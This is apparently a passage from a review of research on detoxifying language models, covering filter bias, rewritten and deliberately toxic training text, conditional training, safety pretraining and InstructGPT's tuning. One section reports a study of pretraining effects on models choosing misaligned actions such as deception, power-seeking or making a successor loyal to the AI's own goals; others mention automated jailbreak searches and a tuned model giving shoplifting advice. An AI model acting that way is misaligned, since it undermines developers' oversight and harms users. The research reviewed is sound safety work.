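If the labels used to train a toxicity filter are biased, the filter will be too. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 in four ways. One method trained the model further on online comments that annotators had labelled non-toxic. The other three left the model's parameters unchanged and used a second model, trained on the same labels, to steer or filter its output.

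Xu and colleagues then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Some came in equivalent pairs, one in African American English and one in White-aligned English, so a difference in perplexity between the two isn't due to the subject. Others mentioned a minority identity, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification made the models somewhat worse at predicting the tweets in White-aligned English, and disproportionately worse at predicting the others. With PPLM, a method that adjusts the network's internal state as it generates text, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned identities.

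Stronger detoxification widened the gap. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on their equivalents. At the strongest setting of GeDi, which combines GPT-2's probabilities with those of a smaller model, the ratio was almost 400. This extreme figure comes from a method that steers the output, so it doesn't show how much harm changing the training text would do.

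Human raters also compared the models' writing on 50 prompts in each dialect. All four detoxified models tended to change the subject, and did so more after prompts in African American English. Raters found the detoxified models' writing less fluent than the original's, except for the model trained further on non-toxic comments.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the words that name these groups occur unusually often in text labelled toxic. A developer who keeps only text labelled non-toxic therefore also removes some of the dialect and some harmless discussion of these groups. Part of the damage may instead come from a difference in the data, since the researchers detoxified the models with online comments but tested them on tweets. But the audit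 of C4 suggests that pretraining filters have the same fault, because C4's word list removed African American English more often than other dialects.

### Rewriting toxic text

Shao and colleagues propose rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it. They fine-tuned four existing base models on their rewritten collection of hate speech, which is closer to what Gehman and colleagues did than to pretraining on rewritten web text. They then had each model continue statements from ToxiGen 25 times, scored the continuations with Detoxify, and calculated the toxicity probability.

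| Model | Before | After, same kinds of target | After, other kinds of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The rewritten text covered targets defined by gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Targets defined by physical and mental disabilities appeared only in the test. The "before" column gives the two groups in that order. The abstract says GPT2-XL's score fell from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best rival methods. The untreated model scored 0.54, so the improvement is larger than the abstract suggests.

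The main results don't include a model fine-tuned on the original hate speech, or on the same amount of unrelated polite text, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from rewriting and how much from fine-tuning on anything milder than the test statements. The thoroughness of the rewriting does seem to matter, though. When Shao and colleagues only asked a language model to rewrite the passages, fine-tuning on the result reduced GPT2-XL's toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.48. The probability fell to 0.26 when they added a second model that marks words to avoid.

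The fine-tuned models also produce less varied text. GPT2-XL's 25 continuations of a prompt contained about half as many distinct three-word sequences, relative to their length, as before fine-tuning. This makes the toxicity figures look better than they should, because 25 similar continuations give the model fewer distinct chances to produce toxic text. The perplexity of the generated text, measured with another model, rose from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT2-XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 for LLaMA2-7B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell by about one to four percentage points.

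### Adding toxic text on purpose

All of these methods assume that less toxic training text is better. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the opposite idea, that a model pretrained on more toxic text is easier to detoxify afterward.

Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters, on C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so a loss of clean text couldn't explain any harm. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

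The 4chan text did little harm to the models' general abilities. When trained on equal numbers of tokens, the clean model scored 31.2% on MMLU and the model with 20% 4chan text scored 32.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models also became better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan text rose, which agrees with *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*.

Up to a share of 20%, the untuned models wrote more toxic text as the share rose. With 10% 4chan text, the score on Gehman and colleagues' prompts was 46.08, compared with 31.15 for the clean model. (The scores come from Perspective, on a scale from 0 to 100.) Li and colleagues then applied several ways of reducing toxicity to both models:

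| Treatment | Clean model: toxicity | Clean model: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.15 | 2.60 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 31.00 | 2.62 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| SFT | 28.00 | 2.68 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.67 | 2.71 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 24.83 | 2.63 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.41 | 2.72 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.33 | 2.88 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

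After every treatment, the model trained on 4chan text produced less toxic text than the clean model. The difference was largest after DPO, when its toxicity score was less than half the clean model's, with almost the same loss on ordinary web text. Its ToxiGen score after DPO was also lower, at 27.45 against 38.86. Adding more 4chan text didn't help much further. After DPO, the score on Gehman and colleagues' prompts was 13.19 with a 15% share of 4chan text and 15.97 with 20%.

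After SFT, the 4chan model has only a small advantage over the clean model, about two points. SFT lowered the 4chan model's score by 20 points and the clean model's by only three, but most of the 20-point drop offset the increase caused by the added text. A developer who used only SFT would gain little from adding abusive text to the corpus.

DPO barely lowered the clean model's score, from 31.15 to 29.67, so the comparison sets a good result against a very weak one. Li and colleagues used general preference pairs. Pairs chosen to discourage toxicity might have helped the clean model more and made any advantage smaller.

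Steering changes the network's internal activity while it writes. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, and Olmo-1B has 384 of them. Li and colleagues chose the 30 heads whose outputs best distinguished toxic from non-toxic text, found the direction in each that separates the two, and shifted the outputs away from the toxic side. Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's score to 7.11, but it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising the loss from 2.62 to 3.23 and perplexity from about 14 to 25.

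It therefore makes sense to compare the two models at a similar loss. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model do about equally well on this test, with toxicity scores of 13.33 at a loss of 2.88 and 14.28 at a loss of 2.85. With weaker steering the 4chan model has an advantage, scoring 20.09 at a loss of 2.65, compared with 20.41 at 2.72 for the clean model. Its advantage is much clearer on ToxiGen, where it scores 8.19 under medium steering and the clean model scores 19.82 under strong steering.

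### Why toxic text might make a model easier to tune

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the frequent finding that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal activity. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and changing one concept also disturbs others. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute value of the cosine of the angle between its direction and any other concept's direction.

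For example, three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular. If they spread out evenly, each has an entanglement of 0.5. One of them can have an entanglement of zero, but only if the other two lie along the same line and have an entanglement of 1. In general, with N directions in M dimensions, and N greater than M, the largest entanglement is at least

√( (N − M) / ((N − 1)M) )

Li and colleagues suspected that a network learns more distinct directions for concepts that appear often in its training text. They tested this on tiny transformers with four internal dimensions, trained on sequences from three artificial sources. The sources contained 12 features in all, too many to fit in four dimensions without some entanglement (the bound is 0.43). When one source was rare, its features were more entangled than those of the other sources. As its share of the training text grew, their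 entanglement fell towards the average. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model trained on clean text will represent it in a direction mixed up with other concepts, and suppressing it will disturb those concepts more.

To look for the same effect in Olmo-1B, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each attention head to predict from the head's output whether the text is toxic. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model (p = 0.0002). But the 4chan model had more heads whose probes were highly accurate, and steering relies on those heads.

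This is reasonable evidence that toxic training text makes toxicity easier to detect inside the model. It is weaker evidence that separability explains the success of DPO, which doesn't use the probes or their directions. The probes also compared the clean model with the 25% version, but the best results after DPO came from models with 10% or 15%. Tuning may instead work because 4chan posts have a distinctive style that it can suppress all at once. A model trained with 10% added text from a polite forum would help separate the effect of toxicity from that of forum posts in general, but Li and colleagues didn't include one.

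Greater separability might also have a drawback. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, the more distinct a bad behaviour is, the shorter the prompt needed to bring it back. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without treatment, it succeeded in 80% of cases on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan one. Under strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5% respectively. With only 200 requests, the difference under steering could easily be chance, but the results are somewhat reassuring because they show no sign that the 4chan model was easier to attack. Li and colleagues didn't report the same test after DPO.

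Li and colleagues used models with a billion parameters and two training runs per mixture, which is too little evidence for their claim to a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic text. Llama 2 was trained on about a hundred times as many tokens. An estimated 4 billion of those tokens were in toxic documents, which is more than the number of 4chan tokens in the 10% version of Olmo-1B. A large model might therefore form a clear concept of toxicity from ordinary web text and gain nothing from more toxic text. Li and colleagues also say that developers should determine the best share by experiment. Without tuning, the model trained on 4chan text is more toxic than the one trained without it.

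### A different result for medical knowledge

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering out text about a dangerous subject needn't make a model's behaviour on that subject harder to control. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

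Most filters discard whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead used a classifier that marks individual tokens as medical, and tried two ways of handling them. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal masks the loss too, but also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Plain next-token training has no way to let a model read text without learning to write it, and loss masking comes close to providing one. They tested it on medicine, so its effect on insults is an open question.

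Removing tokens reduced medical knowledge far more than removing whole documents. An ordinary model matched the largest token-filtered model at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of that model's computation. To match a document-filtered model, it needed about one thirtieth. Restoring the knowledge through further training was also fairly hard, taking 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining.

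However, a lack of knowledge doesn't by itself make a model safe. When asked health questions, the filtered models often rambled, though they sometimes gave fluent but completely false answers, such as claiming that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Such answers are harmful but polite, so a toxicity score wouldn't catch them. A developer would want such a model to decline medical questions.

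Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused unseen health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions barely more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

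Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the results on toxicity. After token removal, medical words are unfamiliar to the model, so it only has to learn to refuse when it meets unfamiliar words. Toxic text consists mostly of words that also occur in harmless sentences, so a model that has read no toxic text can't recognise it by its vocabulary. Rathi and Radford tested part of this explanation by training probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The filtered models did poorly at this because they had learned little about the distinctions within medicine, but they had learned that medicine as a whole was unfamiliar and could tell medical from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model.

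The explanation is plausible, though the experiment didn't use toxic text. If it is right, filtering might make it easier for a model to refuse a rare slur, because the word would be unfamiliar, but harder for it to recognise a veiled insult in everyday words. The poor result is probably more relevant to the filters developers actually use against toxicity, because those filters usually remove whole documents.

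## Experiments that build preferences into pretraining

A model trained on little toxic text generates less of it but is also worse at recognising it. Developers might avoid this trade-off by keeping the toxic text and labelling it. The model then learns from the whole corpus, and developers can later request only the approved kind of text. They can also add text that shows the behaviour they want. Both approaches keep the next-token objective, so they test whether that objective must produce a toxic model when the training text contains abuse.

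### How conditional training works

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a labelling method called conditional training. To reduce toxicity, they took four steps:

1. They split each document into sentences and scored every sentence with Detoxify, the open toxicity classifier.
2. They put a special "good" token before each sentence with a low enough score and a "bad" token before each of the others.
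3. They trained a model on the labelled text with the ordinary next-token loss, so it learned which sentences follow each token.
4. They generated text by starting the model with the good token, and blocked both special tokens from appearing in the output.

They left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled to keep the model used to plain text. They list a very strict threshold for a good sentence, 0.00056, which presumably means Detoxify's estimated probability of toxicity had to be below about 0.06%.

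If x is a sentence, an ideal model trained this way would give it the following probability after the good token:

P(x | good) = P(x) × P(good | x) / P(good)

Suppose that in some context 10% of sentences are toxic, and that the classifier wrongly labels 5% of those as good. Suppose it also labels 98% of the harmless sentences as good. The toxic share after each token is then:

| | Share of all sentences | Toxic share |
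|---|---|---|
| After the good token | 88.7% | 0.6% |
| After the bad token | 11.3% | 84% |
| Both together | 100% | 10% |

The model still matches its training text, as the loss requires, but it produces nearly all of its toxic sentences after the bad token. So the next-token objective doesn't have to produce a toxic model, even from toxic text, if the labels are accurate and the developer controls which token comes first. The formula also resembles the optimum of preference tuning, with P(good | x) in place of exp(r/β). In both cases the model can still produce toxic text but is less likely to.

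CTRL's developers had labelled whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence worked much better. One likely reason is that, with sentence labels, a page on which someone calmly answers an insult gives the model an example of a good sentence following a bad one. Filtering out the page would remove that example, and a single label for the whole page would hide it.

### Conditional training against its rivals

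Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other methods that use the same classifier. Each model had 124 million parameters, the same number as the smallest GPT-2, and was trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile.

| Method | Treatment of toxic text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | same as other text | average toxicity score of 0.0141 |
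| Conditional training | bad token before each toxic sentence | average toxicity score of 0.0011 |
| Filtering | removal of the most toxic documents, with repeats of the rest | second-lowest toxicity |
| Unlikelihood training | training lowers the probability of each toxic token | large reduction, but poor language prediction |
| Reward-weighted regression | lower weight in the loss | slight reduction |
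| Advantage-weighted regression | lower weight, relative to the reward the model expects | slight reduction |

The scores are averages over 4,096 unprompted samples, so they can't be compared with the toxicity probabilities from 25 continuations. Conditional training reduced the average by a factor of about 13. It also offered one of the best trade-offs between good behaviour and general ability when the aim was to avoid generating personal information or badly formatted Python code.

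Reward-weighted regression did poorly because it still trained the model to imitate toxic sentences. It multiplies the loss on each sentence by exp(R/β), where R is minus the toxicity score, and the researchers set β to 1. A sentence scored as certainly toxic therefore still counts exp(−1), or 37%, as much as a clean one.

Conditional training did little harm to general ability. The model was slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, and about as good on a set of language-understanding tasks after further training. The text it generated was somewhat less varied.

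The researchers also had InstructGPT write prompts intended to provoke toxic replies, in ten rounds that each built on the most successful earlier prompts. At the end, the conditionally trained model's replies still had toxicity scores up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. But both models' scores were still rising and had not levelled off, so conditional training made attacks harder without preventing them.

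Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the output, so the test misses any abuse that Detoxify fails to detect. Human readers might find less than a 13-fold improvement.

### Labelling from the start or afterwards

Pretraining a model in the ordinary way and teaching it the labels afterwards would take fewer resources. Korbak and colleagues tested this by switching an ordinary model to labelled text after 50% or 90% of its training. Both versions were more toxic than the model trained with labels throughout, and the one switched at 90% was the more toxic of the two. Both used far more data than normal tuning, which the researchers put at 0.1% to 1.6% of the training budget in two other projects.

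These results support labelling early, but they don't show that it beats RLHF. The later training used the same supervised methods as the pretraining comparison. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because it did worse than supervised tuning. That may be more because reinforcement learning is hard to get working on a model this small than because the method is weak in large assistants.

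Toxicity was still falling when conditional training ended, so more data might have lowered it further. The researchers also cite evidence that larger models forget less of their training data, which would make early labelling more valuable as models grow. They used only one model size in their experiments, so they couldn't test this. They also couldn't show whether the advantage would remain after the elaborate post-training that large models receive.

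In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested a similar method on models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They scored passages of 2,000 tokens with the Perspective API and put a plain-language instruction, such as "This is a non-toxic post," before most of the clearly toxic and clearly non-toxic ones. They left about 65% of the passages unmarked, including all those with intermediate scores.

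When the non-toxic instruction preceded each of Gehman and colleagues' prompts, the labelled models' toxicity probability was on average 61% lower than that of a model trained on unmarked text, and as low as 0.14. Replacing the toxic passages in the training data with non-toxic ones reduced it by only 17%. Adding the instruction to the prompt accounted for 54 of the 61 percentage points. Without it, the labelled models' toxicity probability was only about 7% lower than the ordinary models', and higher than the filtered models'. Labelling pretraining text therefore helps mainly if the developer also adds the instruction to every prompt.

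The labelled models did as well as the ordinary ones on five standard language tests and slightly better at detecting offensive text. Perspective again both labelled the text and scored the results. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 had good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining text. This suggests the method can work in a much larger model, but doesn't show how labels compare with tuning at that size.

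### Rewritten text, refusals and harm tags

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with new text and studied harmful requests instead of toxicity. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and filtered 600 billion tokens with a safety classifier that scored text from 0 (safest) to 5. A language model then rewrote passages scored 1 to 3 to explain their context and risks. For example, a bare catalogue page for postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Shao and colleagues' rewriting aims to remove the abuse and keep the meaning, whereas this kind also adds a point of view.

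The researchers turned the worst passages, scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned those dialogues into articles, which they call moral education. They also inserted a special token, called a harm tag, at random places in unsafe passages.

The model predicts this tag itself, whereas in conditional training a developer supplies the good token and the model continues from it. A search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the tag.

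Before any tuning, the ordinary model went along with 44% of prompts that began a harmful text, and the safety-pretrained model with 11%. Instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, brought the rates close to zero for all the models. The difference came back when the researchers trained the tuned models further on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. They used that stage to measure what each addition to the training text contributed:

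| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harm tags | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest text did slightly worse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exposure to unsafe text. Their explanation is similar to that of Li and colleagues, who found that adding 4chan posts made a model easier to detoxify. But a five-point difference between single models is weak evidence for this explanation. The overall drop from 38.8% to 8.4% is much less likely to be due to chance.

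The tags also had to be present during pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only in instruction tuning, the rate after mathematics training was about 30%. Korbak and colleagues also found that labels added late have less effect, using a model one-fourteenth the size.

The refusal dialogues resemble the test, so some of the improvement may come from more practice at refusing rather than from a deeper difference in the model. A company that tunes a model and never changes it again would gain little from this pretraining on these tests, because instruction tuning alone was enough. The gain is larger for a developer who publishes the model's parameters and can't control what others train it on next.

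### When to introduce the safety text

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety text works best from the first token or only after the model has learned the basics of language. All five researchers had also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, and they used the same 1.7-billion-parameter design with a budget of 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten passages, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or not at all. Each model trained on only safe text until these were added.

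No single starting point was best:

| Test | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 20% or 60% |
| After instruction tuning, ordinary sampling | 20% or 60% |
| After mathematics training, ordinary sampling | 20% |
| All three stages, with SafeBeam | 0% |
| Automatically optimised attacks, with SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |

The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling. General ability changed little with timing. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% with an immediate start, 36.7% with a start at 20%, 35.6% with a start at 60%, and 36.1% with safe text only.

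SafeBeam relies on how well the model predicts the harm tag, so longer experience of the tag probably helps. Probes on the models' internal activity support this explanation, because they separated safe from harmful text best in the models that had seen tags from the start. The advantage of waiting under ordinary sampling is harder to explain. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that early safety text interferes with learning basic language.

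Starting later also means less safety text in total, so it is hard to isolate the effect of timing. The paper reports that more safety text didn't consistently make the models safer. This rules out the explanation that more is always better, but there could still be a best amount, and a model that starts at 20% might be closer to it. Giving every model the same amount of safety text at different times would separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

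### The last text before tuning

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, came closer to that design. They took OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six versions that differed only in the next 500 million tokens. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. The other four were trained on differently filtered web text, discussion of how AI should behave, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. All six then went through the same SFT and DPO.

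After SFT, the web and safety versions differed by only about a point on tests of refusal, instruction-following and general ability. DPO then made both versions refuse fewer harmful requests, since it used general preference pairs that didn't target safety. Averaged over three sets of requests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web version and 24.0 in the safety version. The two declines differed most on XSTest (51.9 points against 35.7) and least on AdvBench (11.7 against 8.4).

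Reinforcement learning on an unrelated task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, had the same effect. Both versions learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 points in the safety version.

Two models with the same test scores can therefore respond differently to the same tuning. In the formula for the optimum, the tuned model depends only on the reward and the starting model. The different responses don't contradict this, because two models can refuse equally often and still give quite different probabilities to particular answers, and because real training stops short of the optimum. So a developer can't tell from test scores after SFT how much of a behaviour will survive the next stage.

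The order of the training text had a large effect. Lu and colleagues gave two more versions the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO reduced refusal much less when the safety text came last:

| Fall in refusal under DPO, percentage points | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety text last | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text first | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

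With the same 500 million tokens of safety text, the protection shrank as pretraining got longer. By a slightly different measure, it was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The uncertainty at 504 billion was larger than the effect. A developer would evidently need to add much more than 500 million tokens of safety text to protect a heavily trained model.

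A model that refuses more often also isn't necessarily less harmful. The safety version refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were. Lu and colleagues describe the effect as a general readiness to refuse.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

Adding documents to the pretraining text can change harmful tendencies other than toxicity. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about deceptive or power-seeking AI makes it more likely to act that way. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles,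 textbook chapters and stories, in which an AI behaves either well or badly in a high-stakes situation.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

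| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The improvement was about as large on the second group of questions, which is the more convincing test because the model couldn't have learned those scenarios from the synthetic documents. The harm from bad examples was small and didn't extend to the second group.

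One percent of the text could have such a large effect because what matters is its share of the passages about an AI facing this kind of choice. Such passages are rare on the web, so five billion extra tokens of them could easily outnumber the originals. The result also fits Andreas's view that a language model infers what sort of author or character it is imitating. When a prompt describes an AI assistant, the model imitates how AI assistants behave in its training text.

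Two-option questions are a limited test of that behaviour. Random guessing would give misaligned answers 50% of the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect weak comprehension rather than bad tendencies. A model that picks the right option might still behave differently when it writes freely or carries out a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions measure inclinations, not the ability to act on them. They also trained each model only once because of the cost.

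The differences persisted through SFT on about two million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the tuned model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices on 9% of the first group of questions, compared with 34% for the tuned ordinary model. Pretraining may add less than those 25 points to the best available tuning, because the safety examples in SFT and DPO mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests. Tuning aimed at deception and power-seeking might have closed more of the gap. General ability also fell, by an average of two to four percentage points across seven tests.

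Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as including them throughout: 15.2% of the tuned model's choices were misaligned, compared with 13.2%. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating most of pretraining.

The documents about badly behaved AI had a less predictable effect. After tuning, the model trained on them throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the tuned ordinary model, though more than the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in tuning, as Li and colleagues argued for toxic text. But in Tice and colleagues' experiments on timing, adding such documents in other ways left the model worse even after tuning. Li and colleagues' result with 4chan posts may also depend on when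 the posts appear in training.

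## Trials of preference tuning against toxic output

Tuning a finished model takes far less computation than training a new one on labelled or rewritten text, and developers mostly rely on tuning to make their models polite. In the InstructGPT trial, tuning made GPT-3 much more useful, with labelers preferring the tuned model's output to the original's 85% of the time. But tuning reduced toxic text only when the prompt asked for respectful language.

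### The set-up of the InstructGPT trial

Ouyang and colleagues chose their 40 or so contractors with a screening test. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank outputs much as the researchers did. They also had to write good replies to delicate prompts and name the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

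The three stages of training used different prompts:

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | a model answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of four to nine outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | none |

The SFT model therefore learned mostly from tasks that labelers had made up, while the later stages of training drew mostly on real use. Little of this material concerned toxicity. About 7% of the reward model's training prompts had sensitive content, and about 0.4% contained an explicit safety constraint.

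A ranking of K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. The reward model's loss for a prompt is the average over that prompt's pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same output appeared in several pairs. They then processed all the pairs from a prompt at once, which stopped the overfitting.

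Labelers agreed with each other on which output was better about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of the labelers whose choices it was trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. It therefore predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

In the last stage, the PPO algorithm adjusted the model to raise the reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over customers' prompts, plus a term for the next-token training that OpenAI mixed in:

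γ × average of log π(z)

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text, and the weight γ was 27.8. The researchers also trained versions without this term.

The KL penalty was very weak, with a strength β of 0.02. Without the pretraining term, if one answer's reward were just 0.1 lower than another's, ideal tuning would divide the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 150, since exp(0.1/0.02) ≈ 148. If the reward model had consistently given toxic answers even slightly lower rewards, the ideal tuned model would hardly ever have written one.

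### Toxicity with and without an instruction

Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity on 5,000 of the prompts collected by Gehman and colleagues, spread evenly over the range of prompt toxicity. This sample includes more toxic prompts than usual, which inflates the scores. Each model always picked its most probable next token and stopped at the first line break, and the Perspective API scored the output. The researchers tried the prompts alone, with an instruction to complete the sentence respectfully, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible.

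| Model, 175 billion parameters | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| SFT model | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| Reinforcement learning without pretraining text | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

The table gives average toxicity scores. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT scored 16% lower than GPT-3. The paper's summary reports about 25% fewer toxic outputs under the same instruction, but a count of toxic outputs need not fall by the same proportion as an average score. Without the instruction, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, and when told to be offensive, its average toxicity score was 40% higher than GPT-3's.

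Asking for respectful output had almost no effect on GPT-3. Tuning made the models more responsive to instructions, whether they asked for respectful or offensive text. When told to be offensive, the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was only slightly more toxic than its GPT-3 counterpart (0.263 against 0.250). At 6 billion parameters, InstructGPT's toxicity score was nearly double GPT-3's (0.512 against 0.261).

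Human ratings agreed with the classifier. Labelers read continuations that three of the 175-billion-parameter models wrote for 1,729 prompts, and rated their toxicity and their continuity, meaning how plausibly each continued its prompt. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when both were given the respectful instruction, and about the same without it. Labelers rated the SFT model the least toxic, but its continuations were also the least plausible and the least liked. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or degenerate text, which would partly explain its low toxicity.

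The trial can't show whether tuning reduced harmful output for ordinary customers. Labelers also checked responses to customers' prompts for faults such as violent content and harmful advice, but these were too rare in all the models for differences between them to be statistically significant. The labelers did judge InstructGPT's outputs more suitable for a customer assistant than GPT-3's.

### Why the reward had so little effect on toxicity

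The main reason is almost certainly that the labelers put helpfulness first during training. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the labelers judged the model by priorities it had not been trained to follow.

In one example, which the researchers picked to illustrate the problem, the prompt is a question about how to shoplift without getting caught. GPT-3 gave a useless reply, more questions of the same kind, as base models often do. InstructGPT answered with a paragraph of suggestions. Tuning made the reply harmful in this case, but a toxicity classifier would probably still give it a low score because it is courteous.

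The sentence fragments in the toxicity test are a less obvious case. About 16% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a continuation of some text. A labeler who puts the user's intention first may well prefer a continuation that suits the opening, even if the opening is rude. If labelers on average ranked rude and polite continuations equally, their rewards would be equal, and the ideal tuned model would keep the SFT model's proportion of toxic text however weak the KL penalty. A lack of ability or a strict penalty is unlikely to explain InstructGPT's toxic continuations, because it could write milder text when told to.

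The pretraining text may have made things slightly worse. With no instruction, the models trained without it had lower toxicity scores at every size:

| Parameters | Without pretraining text | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.213 | 0.228 |
| 6 billion | 0.214 | 0.227 |
| 175 billion | 0.228 | 0.234 |

The differences are small but in the expected direction, since this term rewards the model for predicting web text of every kind. Ouyang and colleagues warn that it could strengthen undesirable behaviour in that text, and suggest filtering out toxic text first. They also suggest having labelers search for a model's worst outputs and adding those to the training data.

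The researchers considered teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, but left it for later work. How much a model should refuse depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse might also refuse harmless requests.

### Preference data about harmlessness

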